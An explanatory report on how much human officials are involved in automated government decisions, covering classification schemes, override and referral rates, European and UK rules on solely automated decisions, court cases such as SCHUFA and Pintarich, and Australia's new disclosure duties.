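# Human involvement in automated government decisions: what people are told about it and why it declines

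## Automated government decisions and the part humans play in them

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that affects a particular person or organisation. Examples include granting a child benefit, refusing a building permit and fining a speeding driver. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make all or part of such a decision. The software may apply a few fixed rules or run a model trained on past cases. Very often an official still plays some part in the process, but that part varies a great deal.

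Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, describe administrative decisions as the legally binding acts by which public authorities settle what is lawful in a specific case. Under Australia's 1977 statute on judicial review, courts look for the final or operative step that determines the matter, and conclusions reached before it do not usually count as decisions. This complicates the regulation of software, which often performs those earlier steps. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Commonwealth of Australia, 2024), a consultation paper, the federal Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that an automated step may influence the outcome so much that it needs the same safeguards as the decision itself.

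Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government uses fairly simple rules. The department's example is a payment that the law grants to anyone over 18. A programmer writes the test, and the software reads the applicant's age from an identity document and approves the payment if the applicant passes. Machine learning is used for tests that are hard to write as precise rules, such as whether a payment is for a "charitable purpose". Developers can train a model on earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, and the model then infers whether a new application meets the test. An auditor can read the age rule, but even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result from the charity model, and prejudices in the old decisions may carry over into the new ones.

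The technique, though, seems to matter less for the human role than one might expect. For *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2023), the same researcher as Roehl, interviewed 43 insiders of Danish government. Most of the opportunities and risks they raised appeared to follow from how much of the decision the software took over, whatever method it used.

### From deciding cases to running systems

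Before automation, officials worked through case files themselves. In a 1980 book, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials "street-level bureaucrats". They had too many cases and too little time, and the rules left them discretion, or room for their own judgement. They did not always use it well. Dutch officials, for example, once gave women students smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes.

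That example comes from *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which updates an account that Bovens and Zouridis first gave in 2002. These offices first used computers as word processors. They later added standard blocks of text for the reasons behind decisions, and then algorithms that worked out the result. Officials became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who typed forms into the system and checked the results. During the 1990s agencies automated the typing too, and with the internet citizens increasingly filled in the forms themselves. In the resulting "system-level" bureaucracy, the people who build and refine the software make the choices that caseworkers once made, but they never see an individual case.

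By 2014 a computer was deciding 77% of child benefit cases at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people in the Netherlands submitted each year. A child benefit case went to an official if the software flagged possible fraud, or if the family had ties abroad and the databases lacked the necessary facts. A set of fraud-risk rules determined which tax returns went to an official. So the choice of which cases a human sees is largely automatic too.

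Like the Netherlands, other countries automate many government decisions. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, cites an estimate by the Swedish National Audit Office that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. He adds that the figure is hard to judge without the agencies' total number of decisions. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four Danish policy areas. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80% of decisions with no official involved. In the fourth, which helps people back to work after long illness, officials handled every case. Australian legislation allowing automated decisions has also grown. The Commonwealth of Australia paper counts 46 Acts that authorise them, and one such provision, on social security, dates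 from 2001.

Zouridis and colleagues limit this account to large agencies that process cases in bulk, and do not extend it to police, schools or social work. They also report 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in system-level bureaucracies still had freedom of choice, though it was now hidden. An official who knows how the software will treat a figure can choose which figure to enter.

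### Five arrangements and one claim

"Screen-level" and "system-level" describe whole agencies, and someone waiting for a benefit needs a finer description. The Commonwealth of Australia paper grew out of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts. It gives five examples of how software and an official can share a decision. The examples fall into a rough order from most human work to least, though the department does not rank them.

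A hypothetical claim illustrates the differences. Ana, a joiner, applies for an income supplement open to anyone who earns less than $1,200 a fortnight. Her employer's payroll record shows $1,400, but $300 of that is repayment for tools she bought for work. The law does not count such repayments as income, so her countable income is $1,100 and she qualifies. The payroll feed includes only the total, but the payslip she uploaded lists the $300 separately.

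In data extraction, the software fetches the records but doesn't analyze them. An official compares the payroll total with the payslip, notices the line for tools, does the subtraction and grants the claim.

With prompts, the software analyses the data and flags points for the official, who then does her own analysis and decides. Ana's file now opens with a warning that her income is $200 over the limit. The official can still grant the claim, and may well do so, but she starts from a wrong figure.

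With a pre-filled letter, the official types the figures from Ana's payslip into a form, the software applies the income test and fills in a decision letter, and the official reads and signs it. The outcome depends almost entirely on what he types. If the form has a single box for earnings, he will probably enter $1,400, and the software will produce a well-worded refusal in which nothing looks wrong to him.

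In a checked proposal, the software does the analysis and proposes a refusal, and the official goes through that analysis before she signs. She opens the payslip, finds the $300 and replaces the refusal with a grant. That replacement is called an override, and the official who checks the software's output before the decision takes effect is called a reviewer.

The last of these is unchecked sign-off, usually called rubber-stamping. The software recommends a refusal, and the reviewer agrees and signs without doing any analysis of his own, or any that the department would call significant. He can still open the payslip with one click and has the same power to override the software. Ana gets a refusal with an official's name on it.

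Full automation lies beyond the five. The refusal goes out overnight, and nobody opens the file unless Ana appeals.

A checked proposal and an unchecked sign-off can involve the same screen, legal powers and signature, and differ only in what the reviewer does before signing. An agency can therefore slide from one to the other without changing its software or job descriptions, and its managers may not notice. All five arrangements fit the term human-in-the-loop, which covers any set-up where an official must act on a case before the decision takes effect. Under any of them, the agency could truthfully say that a human took part in Ana's case.

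### Two other ways of sorting them

Røhl also sorts automation in government decisions into six types, according to how far the software's output determines the decision. Type A is minimal automation, little more than word processing. In type B the software gathers and presents data, in type C it suggests the next procedural step, and in type D it suggests a decision or a narrow range of decisions. Types E and F are both fully automated, but the relations between input and output are fixed and explicit in E, while in F they are implicit and keep changing as the model learns. Type C has no clear counterpart in the Australian list. Røhl's example of type C is DUBU, a Danish child-protection system that leads officials through the required steps of an assessment but lets them choose the intervention.

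Røhl intends these as ideal types, and real agencies mix them. He cites work by Andersson and colleagues on Swedish driving licence permits, where officials handled 5% of cases manually, officials and software shared 41%, and software alone handled 54%. An applicant would learn very little about their own case from a label for the whole system.

Røhl's most useful idea is to classify systems by how officials use them. If officials rely on the suggested decisions and stop making their own assessment, he moves the system from type D to type E, even if somebody still has to press a key. On this view, Ana's rubber-stamped refusal is an automated decision.

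In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute, to model the software as an "oracle machine". The machine runs by itself until it reaches one of certain marked states, where it sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues once it receives an answer. The human is the oracle. The model does not require the human to be right or to answer the same question the same way each time.

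What counts is whether the answer can make a difference. Picture all the ways the program could run as a tree, which branches wherever the human might answer differently. A question is a "real query" only if the tree forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Asking an official to tick "I have read the file" before the software issues the refusal it would have issued anyway is a question, but it is not a real query. The human may also have an emergency stop. Chiodo and colleagues leave that out of the test, because a stopped machine gives no output at all. Four set-ups follow:

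- Human out of the loop: the machine asks nothing and no human can intervene.
- Trivial monitoring: the machine may ask, but none of its questions is a real query. The human can stop it and can do nothing else, so the result, if there is one, depends on the input alone. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function that is independent of the human.
- Endpoint action: the machine asks exactly one real query, then halts and gives the human's answer as its output. This is a "many-one reduction" of the problem to the human.
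- Involved interaction: the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes in between. This is a "Turing reduction".

Their everyday example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject one route is monitoring trivially. If she can choose from several routes, she has an endpoint action. If she gives input throughout, from where and when to travel to the number of stops, the interaction is involved.

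Set side by side, the three schemes line up only roughly:

| Arrangement | Type according to Røhl | Set-up according to Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | B | Endpoint action |
| Prompts | B, or C if the prompts concern procedure | Endpoint action, or involved interaction if official and software go back and forth |
| Pre-filled letter | D | No clean fit |
| Checked proposal | D | Endpoint action, if the reviewer can replace the result |
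| Unchecked sign-off | D by design, E in practice | Endpoint action by design; trivial monitoring if the reviewer can only approve or stop |
| Full automation | E or F | Human out of the loop |

Some cases fit these categories badly. Endpoint action covers both data extraction, where the official does nearly all the thinking, and a proposal that the official merely confirms, because both end in one real query. The formal test shows whether the human can change the output but does not measure how much of the work behind it they did. The pre-filled letter fits badly for another reason. The official's typing is a real query, but the software goes on computing afterwards. If the official can then only sign or refuse to sign, the set-up is neither an endpoint action nor an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues knowingly leave such intermediate cases aside.

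The two classifications disagree about rubber-stamping. Under the formal definition, a reviewer who could override the system but never does is still performing an endpoint action. Røhl would call the same system automated. The formal definition is based on what the human could do and Røhl's classification on what the human does, and a description of a system needs both. Chiodo and colleagues address this gap with a separate list of failures, which includes fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine missed. They also accept that a set-up can slip back into a weaker type, as they think happened with the credit scores of the German company SCHUFA.

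They also argue that more real queries give human oversight more potential, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that moment. The argument has some merit, but they warn that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement. The number of questions an official answers is also a poor guide to how much authority the official has. In Ana's claim, an official who answers twenty yes-or-no questions about her can give more than a million different combinations of answers (2 to the power of 20) and still have nowhere to record that the $300 was for tools.

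### Level and nature

All these schemes mix up the level of human involvement with its nature. The level is how much authority the human has over the outcome, while the nature is what the human sees, does and can change. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a comparable distinction about the machine's role, with a model that separates which functions a designer automates (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) from how far each is automated.

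A reviewer's authority and the information she sees can vary separately. Two reviewers might each have the authority to turn a refusal into a grant, but the first sees the payslip, the calculation and the text of the income rule, while the second sees only Ana's name, the word "refuse" and two buttons. Their level of involvement is the same, but only the first has much chance of helping Ana. If both had the full file but the second needed a supervisor's consent before any override, they would differ in authority instead.

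How much a reviewer can help a claimant depends on what the reviewer can change. Suppose a reviewer may correct Ana's income figure but not the result. That is enough for Ana, because once the reviewer enters $1,100, the software runs again and grants the claim. It would not help a claimant whose problem involved something the form has no field for. The level and nature of human involvement overlap, since a person who can change nothing also has no authority, but they are worth considering separately. The statement "A human reviews every decision" specifies neither. Both are needed to judge whether human involvement is meaningful in the legal sense, which requires that the person can and does influence the outcome.

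### How often a human changes anything

So far the subject has been a single case. Across a whole system, two numbers show how much human review changes. The referral share is the fraction of all cases that reach a human before the decision takes effect. The override rate is the fraction of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the software's output. They multiply:

changed outcomes = all cases × referral share × override rate

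Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims in its first year with a new system and refers 30% of them to reviewers, who change the outcome in 5% of the cases they see. They change 1,500 outcomes that year. Some years later, the agency still receives 100,000 claims, but it refers 10% and the reviewers change 2% of those, or 200 outcomes. The referral share has fallen to a third of its earlier level and the override rate to two fifths. Because these declines multiply, the number of changed outcomes has fallen by a factor of 7.5.

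The referral share and the override rate can each mislead on their own. If the agency refers 10% of cases and reviewers change 8% of those, the override rate is higher than in the first year, but the number of changed outcomes has fallen from 1,500 to 800. Under unchecked sign-off, the referral share is 100% but the override rate is near zero. Under data extraction, the referral share is also 100%, but there is no override rate to measure because the software hasn't produced a result that a person could replace.

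A falling total does not prove that anything has gone wrong, either. If the developers add a field for tool repayments, reviewers have one fewer kind of error to correct, and the override rate should drop. It would also drop if reviewers had stopped opening payslips. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many of the software's errors got past the reviewers, which neither number includes. Both numbers also leave out errors in the cases nobody referred, unless someone looks for those separately.

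Real figures tend to be incomplete. The Dutch figures imply that 23% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 10% of tax returns were referred to officials, but Zouridis and colleagues do not report how often those officials departed from anything the software had proposed. How cases are selected also matters. Ana's data are complete, she has no ties abroad and nothing marks her as a fraud risk. Under selection rules like the Dutch ones for child benefit, her claim would never reach an official, so the override rate among claims that did would not help her.

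In both years, the agency in the example could state on its website, "Our officials review claims before a decision is made." That would describe what happens to three claimants in ten in the first year and one in ten in the later year. Ana can't tell from the statement in either year whether an official reviewed her claim, or whether that official could have done anything about the $300. Should governments tell people how much a human did in their own case, and what that human had the power to change? Does human intervention decline once a system is established, and if so, why?

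## When the law counts a human as involved

European data protection law gives people several rights only when no human was meaningfully involved in a decision. The organisation must then disclose that it automated the decision, and the person can often ask for a human to review it, give their own side and contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that in the UK these rights don't arise if an official was meaningfully involved, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

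When an agency says its officials review every case, it is also making a claim about which rules apply to it. In the case of Ana, the joiner whose tool repayments pushed her recorded income over the limit, an official signs the refusal without opening her payslip. If the signature counts as human involvement, the agency owes her none of the special safeguards. If it doesn't, she may be able to insist that somebody look at the payslip, which is all she needs. An agency with a backlog has a reason to argue that the signature counts.

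### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. European regulators read Article 22 as a ban, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. They don't accept a token human check as a way around it.

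The ban has exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. For contracts and consent, the GDPR requires at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. Government agencies will mostly rely on legal authorisation, where the GDPR is less specific. It requires the authorising statute to lay down "suitable measures", so a benefit claimant's protection depends a good deal on what the legislature wrote.

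The GDPR's rules on disclosing automated decisions and the logic behind those decisions refer back to Article 22. An organisation that denies making such decisions can therefore also decline to explain them. The German credit agency SCHUFA did roughly this when a woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked for her data. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

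The German court hearing her case thought this left a gap, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't have the information. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that this conclusion rested on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

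On the same reasoning, a public body's decision may count as automated even if an official later signs it. If a fraud unit scores claims and the benefits office refuses nearly everyone with a bad score, the score may be the decision. The Court of Justice did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly", and a national court would have to find out how officials actually use the score. Australian courts, by contrast, usually look for the final or operative step.

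In 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, seems to have dropped the idea in its first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the restructuring of Article 22 among the proposals that appear to have been removed. That draft was only a negotiating text, but in October 2026 Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law and said the Commission had tried to change how it works.

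### The British version

The UK has made the rule more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition to a framework led by safeguards. The articles divide the work as follows:

- Article 22A defines a significant decision and a solely automated one.
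- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.
- Article 22C lists the safeguards for other significant automated decisions as well: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

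Everything turns on the definition in Article 22A. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the human to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
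- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Influence, authority and training concern what the reviewer is able to do, while assessing the decision and considering the data concern what she does with each file. The ICO wants her to apply the criteria every time she decides about a person, so an agency can't satisfy them with ad hoc spot checks. If reviewers look at one file in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated. Designing the software doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone knows who the claimants are. Typing in data for the system to decide on doesn't count either, so an official who signs whatever pre-filled letter comes back probably doesn't count as involved.

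The ICO can treat an ordinary review as meaningful involvement. In one of its examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as enough.

The draft also leaves another way to avoid the law's requirements, which could matter a good deal to governments. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, so a shop's software that rejects certain payment cards is only applying a rule that a human set earlier. An agency that relies on fixed rules might argue that comparing Ana's pay with an income limit is no different. The ICO would probably disagree, since it gives benefit and tax decisions as examples of significant decisions. But its worked example on benefits involves profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone,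 so it is unclear whether applying a simple rule counts as making a decision.

None of this guidance is final. The consultation opened on 31 March 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was still collecting material for the code in the autumn.

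Practice seems to fall well short of the draft guidance. An impact assessment published with it, ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO's work with more than 30 employers found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight. Those are employers rather than public agencies, but the legal test is the same.

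### Uber and the easy case

The largest recent penalty under the European rule also concerns a private company. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it cut drivers off from its platform. The case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case and published an official account, *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber deactivated accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority classed these deactivations as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention", and as significant because a driver whose account is blocked can't earn through the platform.

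According to the Dutch announcement, which Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes at length, Uber had also failed to inform drivers sufficiently. Both failings depended on the same finding about the human role. Uber disputes part of that finding and, in a news report carried by Euronext, denied ever automating permanent deactivations. It also argued that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

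The case is a fairly easy test of the law. The authority found that no human was involved, so it did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do. It would have had to decide that if the company had paid someone to click "confirm" on each deactivation.

### A letter nobody decided to send

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, raises the different question of whether a decision exists at all. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a taxpayer who owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software produced a letter saying the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including the interest, by 30 January 2015.

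The official did not read the letter before it went out. He later said he had made no decision about the interest and could not explain how the sentence about it got into the letter. He could legally have waived the full amount, but he wrongly believed that anything above $75,000 needed a senior officer's approval. Pintarich paid on time, with money borrowed from a bank on the strength of the letter. *‘It is a bad look’* recounts that in May 2016 the tax office told him it had sent the letter in error and demanded about $361,000 in interest within 14 days.

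All three appeal judges agreed that, on a natural reading, the letter settled the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they found no decision to waive the interest because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted that decisions generally involve such a process, but noted that a person can make one without explicit mental engagement, or make one that differs from what he intended. He was also sceptical of applying the usual reasoning where "intelligent" systems decide. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

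Article 22 gives people in Europe extra protection when a decision involves no human thought, whereas in Pintarich's case the lack of human thought meant that he had no decision to rely on. He had no way of knowing that the official who issued the letter hadn't read it. The same reasoning might leave someone who receives an adverse letter with no decision to challenge. The ruling probably matters most where no statute authorises a computer to decide, since officials also use templates and software under many powers that Parliament expected a human to exercise.

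English law tends to focus on the person who holds the power to decide. If Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, that official must make it. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) recalls a case in which a Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. Sales suggests that automated tools could be lawful where the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

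The test is very close to the ICO's list, but failing it has a different consequence. Article 22C requires safeguards when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, whereas in administrative law the decision may be unlawful. That risk is greatest where the statute gives the official discretion, for example to judge whether someone is of good character. A fixed income limit leaves much less judgment to hand over to a machine.

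### Knowing enough about the tool

An official can study a file carefully and still not know how the software reached its recommendation. Huq argues that English law already has a rule for this, from a 1970s dispute about schools. A newly elected council in Tameside had abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry the plan out. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords examined whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Lord Diplock thought he had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

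Huq would extend this duty of inquiry from the facts of a case to the tool. The more an authority relies on an AI recommendation, the more it needs to know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. In Ana's case, the authority could usefully ask whether the payroll feed separates wages from repayments. A single phone call might settle the question for every claimant with the same problem.

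Courts are reluctant to second-guess an authority's inquiries. The authority chooses what to look into, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whose work Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is adequate for AI and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because information about the tool becomes central to a rational decision once the authority relies heavily on it.

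Huq's version has the advantage that courts could adopt it without changing the test. But an agency with a respectable validation report from its supplier would probably pass the test, even if no reviewer had read the report. Sales would have courts examine more closely what the human decision-maker considered, including how accurate the system is in live use and which relevant factors it leaves out. The law firm Browne Jacobson already warns local councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

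The duty applies regardless of how much the human did, so it covers the assisted decisions that Article 22C leaves out. But it is an awkward remedy for an individual. Ana would first have to find out that the agency had used a tool, and then go to court.

### Twenty seconds and twenty minutes

Another claimant, Ben, also has a payroll record showing $1,400, but his payslip lists no repayments. The software correctly proposes a refusal. The reviewer might read the word "refuse" and approve it in 20 seconds. Or she might spend 20 minutes opening the payslip, looking for anything the law doesn't count as income, checking the dates and redoing the sum before approving the same refusal.

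Ben's letter, the override rate, and the reviewer's powers and training are the same in both cases. Under the ICO's draft, though, only the longer review is meaningful, because it is the only one in which she assesses the decision and takes the data into account. The quick approval counts as solely automated despite her signature, so Ben would be entitled to the safeguards in Article 22C after it, but not after the long review. That seems reasonable, since the long review already gave him most of what a right to human intervention is meant to provide.

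A reviewer must be able to change the result, but she can still count as involved if she leaves it unchanged. A rule that required overrides would push reviewers to reject correct results to show that they were paying attention.

The ICO's criteria also don't include the time a reviewer spends, which is only a rough guide to whether a human was meaningfully involved. A reviewer may need only twenty seconds to confirm from an identity document that a 16-year-old has applied for a payment restricted to adults. But even a twenty-minute review may achieve nothing if the agency's screen leaves out the payslip. In Ana's case, a reviewer could study the payroll total all afternoon and still not learn about the tools.

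The SCHUFA approach works less well for this pair. In that case, banks nearly always refused people with poor scores, which was evidence that they relied heavily on the scores. But reviewers at an agency with very accurate software would also agree with it nearly every time, even if they spent 20 minutes on each file. A high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate, but it can't settle the question without some evidence of what the reviewers did.

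It is less clear how Pintarich would apply to a reviewer who clicks "approve" on a refusal with little thought. The official in that case never meant to waive the interest, whereas the reviewer presumably does mean to refuse the claim. An Australian court might find that this intention is enough of a mental process to make the refusal a decision.

### Crossing the line without changing the software

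Ben had the same software, screen and powers in both reviews. A system can therefore cross the legal line solely because officials stop checking its proposals and start rubber-stamping them. Its classification would stay the same under the formal test of Chiodo and colleagues, but European law is closer to Røhl's classification, which depends on what officials do.

The consequences differ between the two regimes. In the UK, the agency must then give claimants the Article 22C safeguards, while in the EU it may need a legal basis it never sought. If its statute authorises officials, not computers, to decide, a lawful system could become prohibited even though everyone carries on working as usual. The change can also reverse if managers cut caseloads and reviewers start opening payslips again.

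Whether the law counts a human as involved can vary between files handled by the same system, as well as between systems. The ICO applies its criteria to each decision, so the same office could meet them on a quiet day but not during a backlog. The agency might not know which files met the criteria.

Staffing figures give a rough check on whether reviewers examine each file. If an agency refers 30,000 claims a year to reviewers, spending 20 minutes on each takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time officials. Spending 20 seconds on each takes 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. An agency that gives all 30,000 to one official as a part-time duty can't credibly say that someone examines each file.

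Evidence about individual cases has to come from records. Under the GDPR, organisations are responsible for demonstrating that they process data lawfully and transparently, and the ICO, in its draft, tells them to keep a record of how the human was involved. A name and a time of approval would show little about that involvement. Ben's two reviews could leave identical entries unless the system also logged when the reviewer opened the file and whether she looked at the payslip.

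## What governments must tell people

A log showing when a reviewer opened Ana's payslip would be in the agency's files. Ana has only the letter refusing her income supplement. The letter has an official's name on it, but she can't tell from it whether that official read anything. The agency may owe her more than the letter, through any of three channels.

In general publication, the agency makes information about a system public, for example in a register or a privacy policy. Ana could read it before she applies, but it won't mention her claim. An individual notice goes to the person affected and covers how the agency decided her case, so it usually comes in or with the decision letter. With explanation on request, the agency explains a decision only to people who ask, and Ana may see no reason to ask about a refusal that looks correct.

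Rules also differ in what they require agencies to disclose. Most require an agency to disclose that it uses software. Some require it to describe how much the software contributed, so Ana can roughly infer what was left to the official. Very few cover the official's work, which can change even if the software stays the same.

### Australia's new privacy policies

Australia relies mainly on general publication. In 2024 its parliament amended the Privacy Act to make organisations disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies, and the duty starts on 10 December 2026. It binds federal agencies as well as businesses with a turnover above $3 million. The regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which also oversees freedom of information. According to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), the duty applies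 when three conditions hold:

- The agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

Ana's claim seems to meet all three conditions. The software uses her pay record, and the Act lists granting or refusing a statutory benefit among the decisions that may affect someone's rights or interests. Favourable decisions also count, and so does a failure to decide.

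The privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information the software uses. It must also list separately the kinds of decisions that software makes alone and the kinds in which software does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The policy does not have to include anything else about the human role.

Under the explanatory memorandum to the amending bill, software's help is substantial if it is a key factor in the person's decision, and direct if it is directly connected with making it. The OAIC illustrates the difference with a spreadsheet at a domestic violence crisis line. A formula that scores callers and ranks them for a human worker is both substantially and directly related to the worker's choice of whom to help first. A formula that calculates a caller's age from her date of birth may be directly related to that choice, but not substantially.

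This test separates Ana's five arrangements only roughly. Data extraction probably falls outside the duty, because the software only fetches records. Prompts may fall inside it, if the warning that she is $200 over the limit is a key factor in the official's decision. A pre-filled letter, a checked proposal and an unchecked sign-off almost certainly fall inside it. The agency could cover all three with one sentence, which would still be true after officers stopped opening payslips: "A computer program helps our officers decide income supplement claims."

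Ana's lawyer could argue that software alone made the decision if the refusal was signed without being read, and the British regulator would agree. But the Australian provision has no equivalent of the British phrase "meaningful human involvement", and the agency could cite the signature as evidence that a person was involved. Until a court or the regulator settles the question, most agencies will probably list such decisions as assisted.

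### What the September guidance adds

In its May paper, the OAIC asked the public what should count as an assisted decision. In one hypothetical case, an aged care insurer's staff use a chatbot, GPTea, to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible, but the staff always make the final decision. The OAIC also asked respondents to rank possible factors, including how much people rely on the software's output and how able and likely they are to override it.

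The regulator published its guidance on 30 September. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duty can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the software's recommendation, ranking or assessment substantially influences it. It matters how much the person relies on the software, whether they can override it and where it sits in the workflow. The firm advises organisations to look at how their systems work in practice rather than assume that human approval exempts them. On that approach, GPTea would almost certainly be covered.

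An agency therefore has to examine what its officials do, at least when it isn't obvious whether the software is a key factor, but it doesn't have to publish what it finds. For example, it could discover that reviewers accept every proposed refusal within seconds, conclude that the duty applies, and only add "income supplement claims" to its list of assisted decisions. Organisations generally don't have to reveal source code, the precise workings of an algorithm or confidential commercial information either.

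Thomsons' *Opening the black box* notes that the duty covers decisions made from 10 December 2026 onwards, even if the agency set up the program or collected the information before then. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) recommends that organisations audit every program they use in making decisions, including those from outside suppliers. The audit would be a good time to record what officials do with each program's output, though the three conditions do not require a permanent record of it.

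The Act also does not give Ana a notice, an explanation or a human review. The OAIC acknowledges this and calls the duty less onerous than the one in Western Australia, where a separate law took effect on 1 July 2026. That law requires the public bodies and others it covers to notify people when they use automation and personal information to make significant decisions about them. They must also provide information on request about how they use the automation, and let people ask for human intervention. A Perth resident may therefore have a right to a notice from a state agency but not from a federal one.

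Organisations must keep their privacy policies up to date. If the agency removes officials from income supplement claims, it has to edit its policy to move those claims from the list of decisions software assists with to the list of decisions software makes alone. If officials stop checking the software's proposals but still sign them off, the agency doesn't have to edit the policy unless it accepts that signing a proposal without reading it leaves the software as the sole decision-maker.

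### What agencies already had to publish

A much older disclosure duty, under the Freedom of Information Act, requires federal agencies to publish "operational information", meaning the information they use to make decisions or recommendations that affect the public. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) considers that this includes their use of automated decision-making. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025. All 23 had statutory authority to automate decisions, under 64 statutes in total.

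Four of the agencies (17%) disclosed in their published information that they used automated decision-making. Nine others referred to it without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. Even those four were unclear about how they used it. The OAIC found no agency with a published policy or guidelines on the subject.

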